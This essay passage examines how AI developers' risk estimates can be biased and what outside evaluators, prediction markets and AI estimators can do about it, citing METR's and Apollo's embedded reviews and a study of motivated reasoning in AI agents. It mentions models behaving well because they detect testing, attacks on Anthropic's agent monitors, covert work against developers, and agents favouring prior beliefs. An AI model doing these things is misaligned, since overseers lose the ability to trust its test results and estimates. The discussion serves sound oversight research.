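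Considering the opposite can correct errors in either direction. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Their bias fell much more when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. After every reassuring test, a safety team could ask whether it would have called the test a good one if the model had failed.

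Evidence suggests that the method works on people with a side to defend. In Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment with the motorcyclist's lawsuit, some pairs of participants had to list the weaknesses of their own cases before bargaining. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. That is one of the largest effects of any method described here, and the participants had the kind of bias that matters at a developer. But they had held their side for less than an hour, and the case file gave them plenty of weaknesses to find. Staff who have defended a system for a year may list weaknesses they have already learned to dismiss.

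### Training and internal markets

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues assigned some of several thousand volunteers to a short course in probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates, and watch for common mistakes. Chang and colleagues later reported that less than an hour of training had improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of the tournament.

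The course addressed errors of reasoning, and most of the volunteers had no stake in the answers. An hour of it might still be worth a safety team's time, because practice with base rates should reduce mistakes such as moving an estimate towards 50% after irrelevant news. But the training would probably do little to correct the bias of a team that hopes its product is safe, and skilled forecasters may even be better at finding respectable reasons for the answer they prefer.

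In an internal prediction market, employees bet on whether an event will happen. They trade a contract that pays $1 if it does, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Market prices were more accurate than forecasts by the companies' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower.

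Google's markets also had an optimistic bias. In an earlier paper, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that newly hired employees tended to bet on outcomes that were good for Google, and that the optimism was significantly stronger on days when the company's shares were rising. Employees who sat near each other also traded alike. This is probably the closest field evidence to an AI developer's problem, because employees of a technology company made more hopeful forecasts about its projects when there was good news about its value. A rising share price can be evidence that projects are going well, so the pattern doesn't prove drift, but it suggests that a shared mood can affect a market's prices.

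More experienced traders at Google bet against the bias, and it shrank over time. They could do so because the questions resolved quickly and the profits were worth having. Neither would be true of a contract on catastrophe. Someone who pays 0.1 cents for a contract with an expected value of 1 cent makes 0.9 cents on average, possibly after years of waiting, and may be unable to collect if the catastrophe happens.

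### What outside reviewers add

Outside reviewers usually have no earlier decision to defend and no shares in the company. They can also know things that staff do not. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators think of new ways to probe a system and bring specialised knowledge. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities, which the people who built those systems presumably also wanted to find.

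Reviewers can also ask a developer to confirm the assumptions behind its risk estimate. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, it read an unredacted draft of the company's internal critique and had the company complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its argument most depended on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so readers could not check the evidence themselves and had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR has less reason to want a particular answer.

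Independent review does not fix a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the results will reassure outside reviewers as well as the developer's own staff.

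Reviewers may also lack time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

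### How reviewers can become biased

Payment is the most familiar threat to an outside reviewer's independence. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would use their own money, which avoids the conflict of interest but limits how much they can do.

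Paid review can be biased even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose that half of all evaluators sincerely tend to reach reassuring conclusions and half tend to reach worrying ones. Each year, developers renew the contracts of 90% of the reassuring evaluators and 60% of the worrying ones. After three renewals, reassuring evaluators make up 77% of those still working. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the remaining 23% would come to share their client's view.

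Relying on a developer for access creates a similar risk, even when no money is involved. An evaluator who needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to avoid conflict with that developer. A developer that chooses what the evaluator sees can also influence the conclusion, even if the evaluator is honest. Evaluators can face pressure in the other direction too. An organisation that exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI may attract donors and staff more easily when it finds some. Using several evaluators with different funders and views would help more than searching for a neutral one.

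Vetoes over publication, like the one Anthropic held over METR's earlier review, can also bias the public record. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. The fear is reasonable, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence about a risk. Someone at the company then has to decide how to treat it, and will find it easier to treat it as a secret than as evidence when the finding is unwelcome.

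### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. By late November, their progress differed considerably.

Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators start with less access and may have to earn more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out conditions for evaluators, including that they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

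OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, collects the terms for each of the four organisations involved.

| Developer and evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Broad risk assessment | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
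| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, over four months | OpenAI approves which staff Apollo can talk to freely |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
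| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise for one evaluator, METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, which should reduce the risk that friendly working relationships soften an assessment. METR's November review of automated research suggests that awkward findings can become public, though METR did not dispute that the risk was low.

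Assessors in OpenAI's programme can see much less than an employee could. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with staff because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

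An assessor with model checkpoints and test results can form her own view of the danger. To judge whether staff changed their risk estimate for a good reason, she also needs the missing messages, to see what they said to each other before and after a piece of news. Another gap, thezvi points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if OpenAI declines to confirm something that employees said in conversation, Apollo cannot publish it without independent proof. But Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the restrictions on its reporting "meta-transparency". This protection at least lets readers distinguish a complete result from one with missing evidence.

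Employees may not speak openly to outside assessors. While OpenAI was completing the contracts, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the two will be more careful about what they tell an assessor, and those with worrying news have the most reason to keep quiet.

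### AI systems as estimators

An AI system has no shares or career that would benefit from a launch. Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the experts in a Delphi panel with language models to estimate the probabilities that a safety case needs. Their main argument is that outsiders cannot reproduce a human expert's judgement but could rerun the same simulated panel and read its reasoning.

With simulated experts, a developer could also test whether irrelevant news, such as record sales, changes a risk estimate. The developer could give a language model the safety evidence in one session and the same evidence plus the sales figures in another, then compare the answers. This is impossible with a team of people, who cannot forget the sales figures once they have heard them. If the figures changed the estimate, the developer would know by how much and could leave them out.

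A panel of simulated experts built on one model is more like one person answering repeatedly than a group. The experts can have different names and specialities but still share whatever the model learned in training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Running the panel again would reproduce both the answer and the bias.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) provides evidence that such biases exist. Yang gave four AI agents identical data under different labels in 1,800 runs. In the medical task, an agent decided from 20,000 artificial health records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol in some runs and Covid-19 vaccination in others, having already established that all four agents considered alcohol the more likely cause.

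The data were designed so that an agent would get the wrong answer if it adjusted for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure. This mistake hid the harm in one version of the data, where the exposure was harmful, and made a harmless exposure look dangerous in a second version. The table shows how often each agent chose the mistaken analysis for its final answer.

| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called vaccination | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called vaccination |
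|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent with sound reasons to analyse alcohol and vaccines differently should have done so in both versions. Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often whenever it led to the conclusion they already judged likely. Claude did this only in the version where the exposure was harmful. After finding the correct analysis in that version, it ran about four times as many further commands if the label was vaccination, as if the answer were still in doubt.

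Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. The agents favored their existing beliefs, which is closer to confirmation bias than to the wishful thinking of a hopeful employee, because they had no reason to prefer either answer. This would matter for deployment risk if training had biased a model toward the view that its maker's systems are safe, or that AI systems in general are dangerous. Training data contain plenty of both opinions.

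The problem does not seem inevitable. GPT-5.6 Sol often applied one fixed rule regardless of the result, though its answers in a task about election fraud still varied somewhat with the country's name. Clearer instructions partly helped GLM. In the harmful version, the gap between how often it blamed alcohol and how often it blamed vaccination fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the prompt also identified which measurements came after the exposure.

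A developer could adapt the experiment before trusting an AI system with a risk report. It would give the system the same test results and incident logs three times, attributing them first to the developer's own model, then to a rival's model and then to an unnamed one. Different estimates would not by themselves prove a bias, since a company's record is legitimate evidence about its safeguards. But if the system accepted a reassuring test as well designed when it was attributed to one company and criticized the identical test when it was attributed to another, nobody should use the system's estimate as an independent check.
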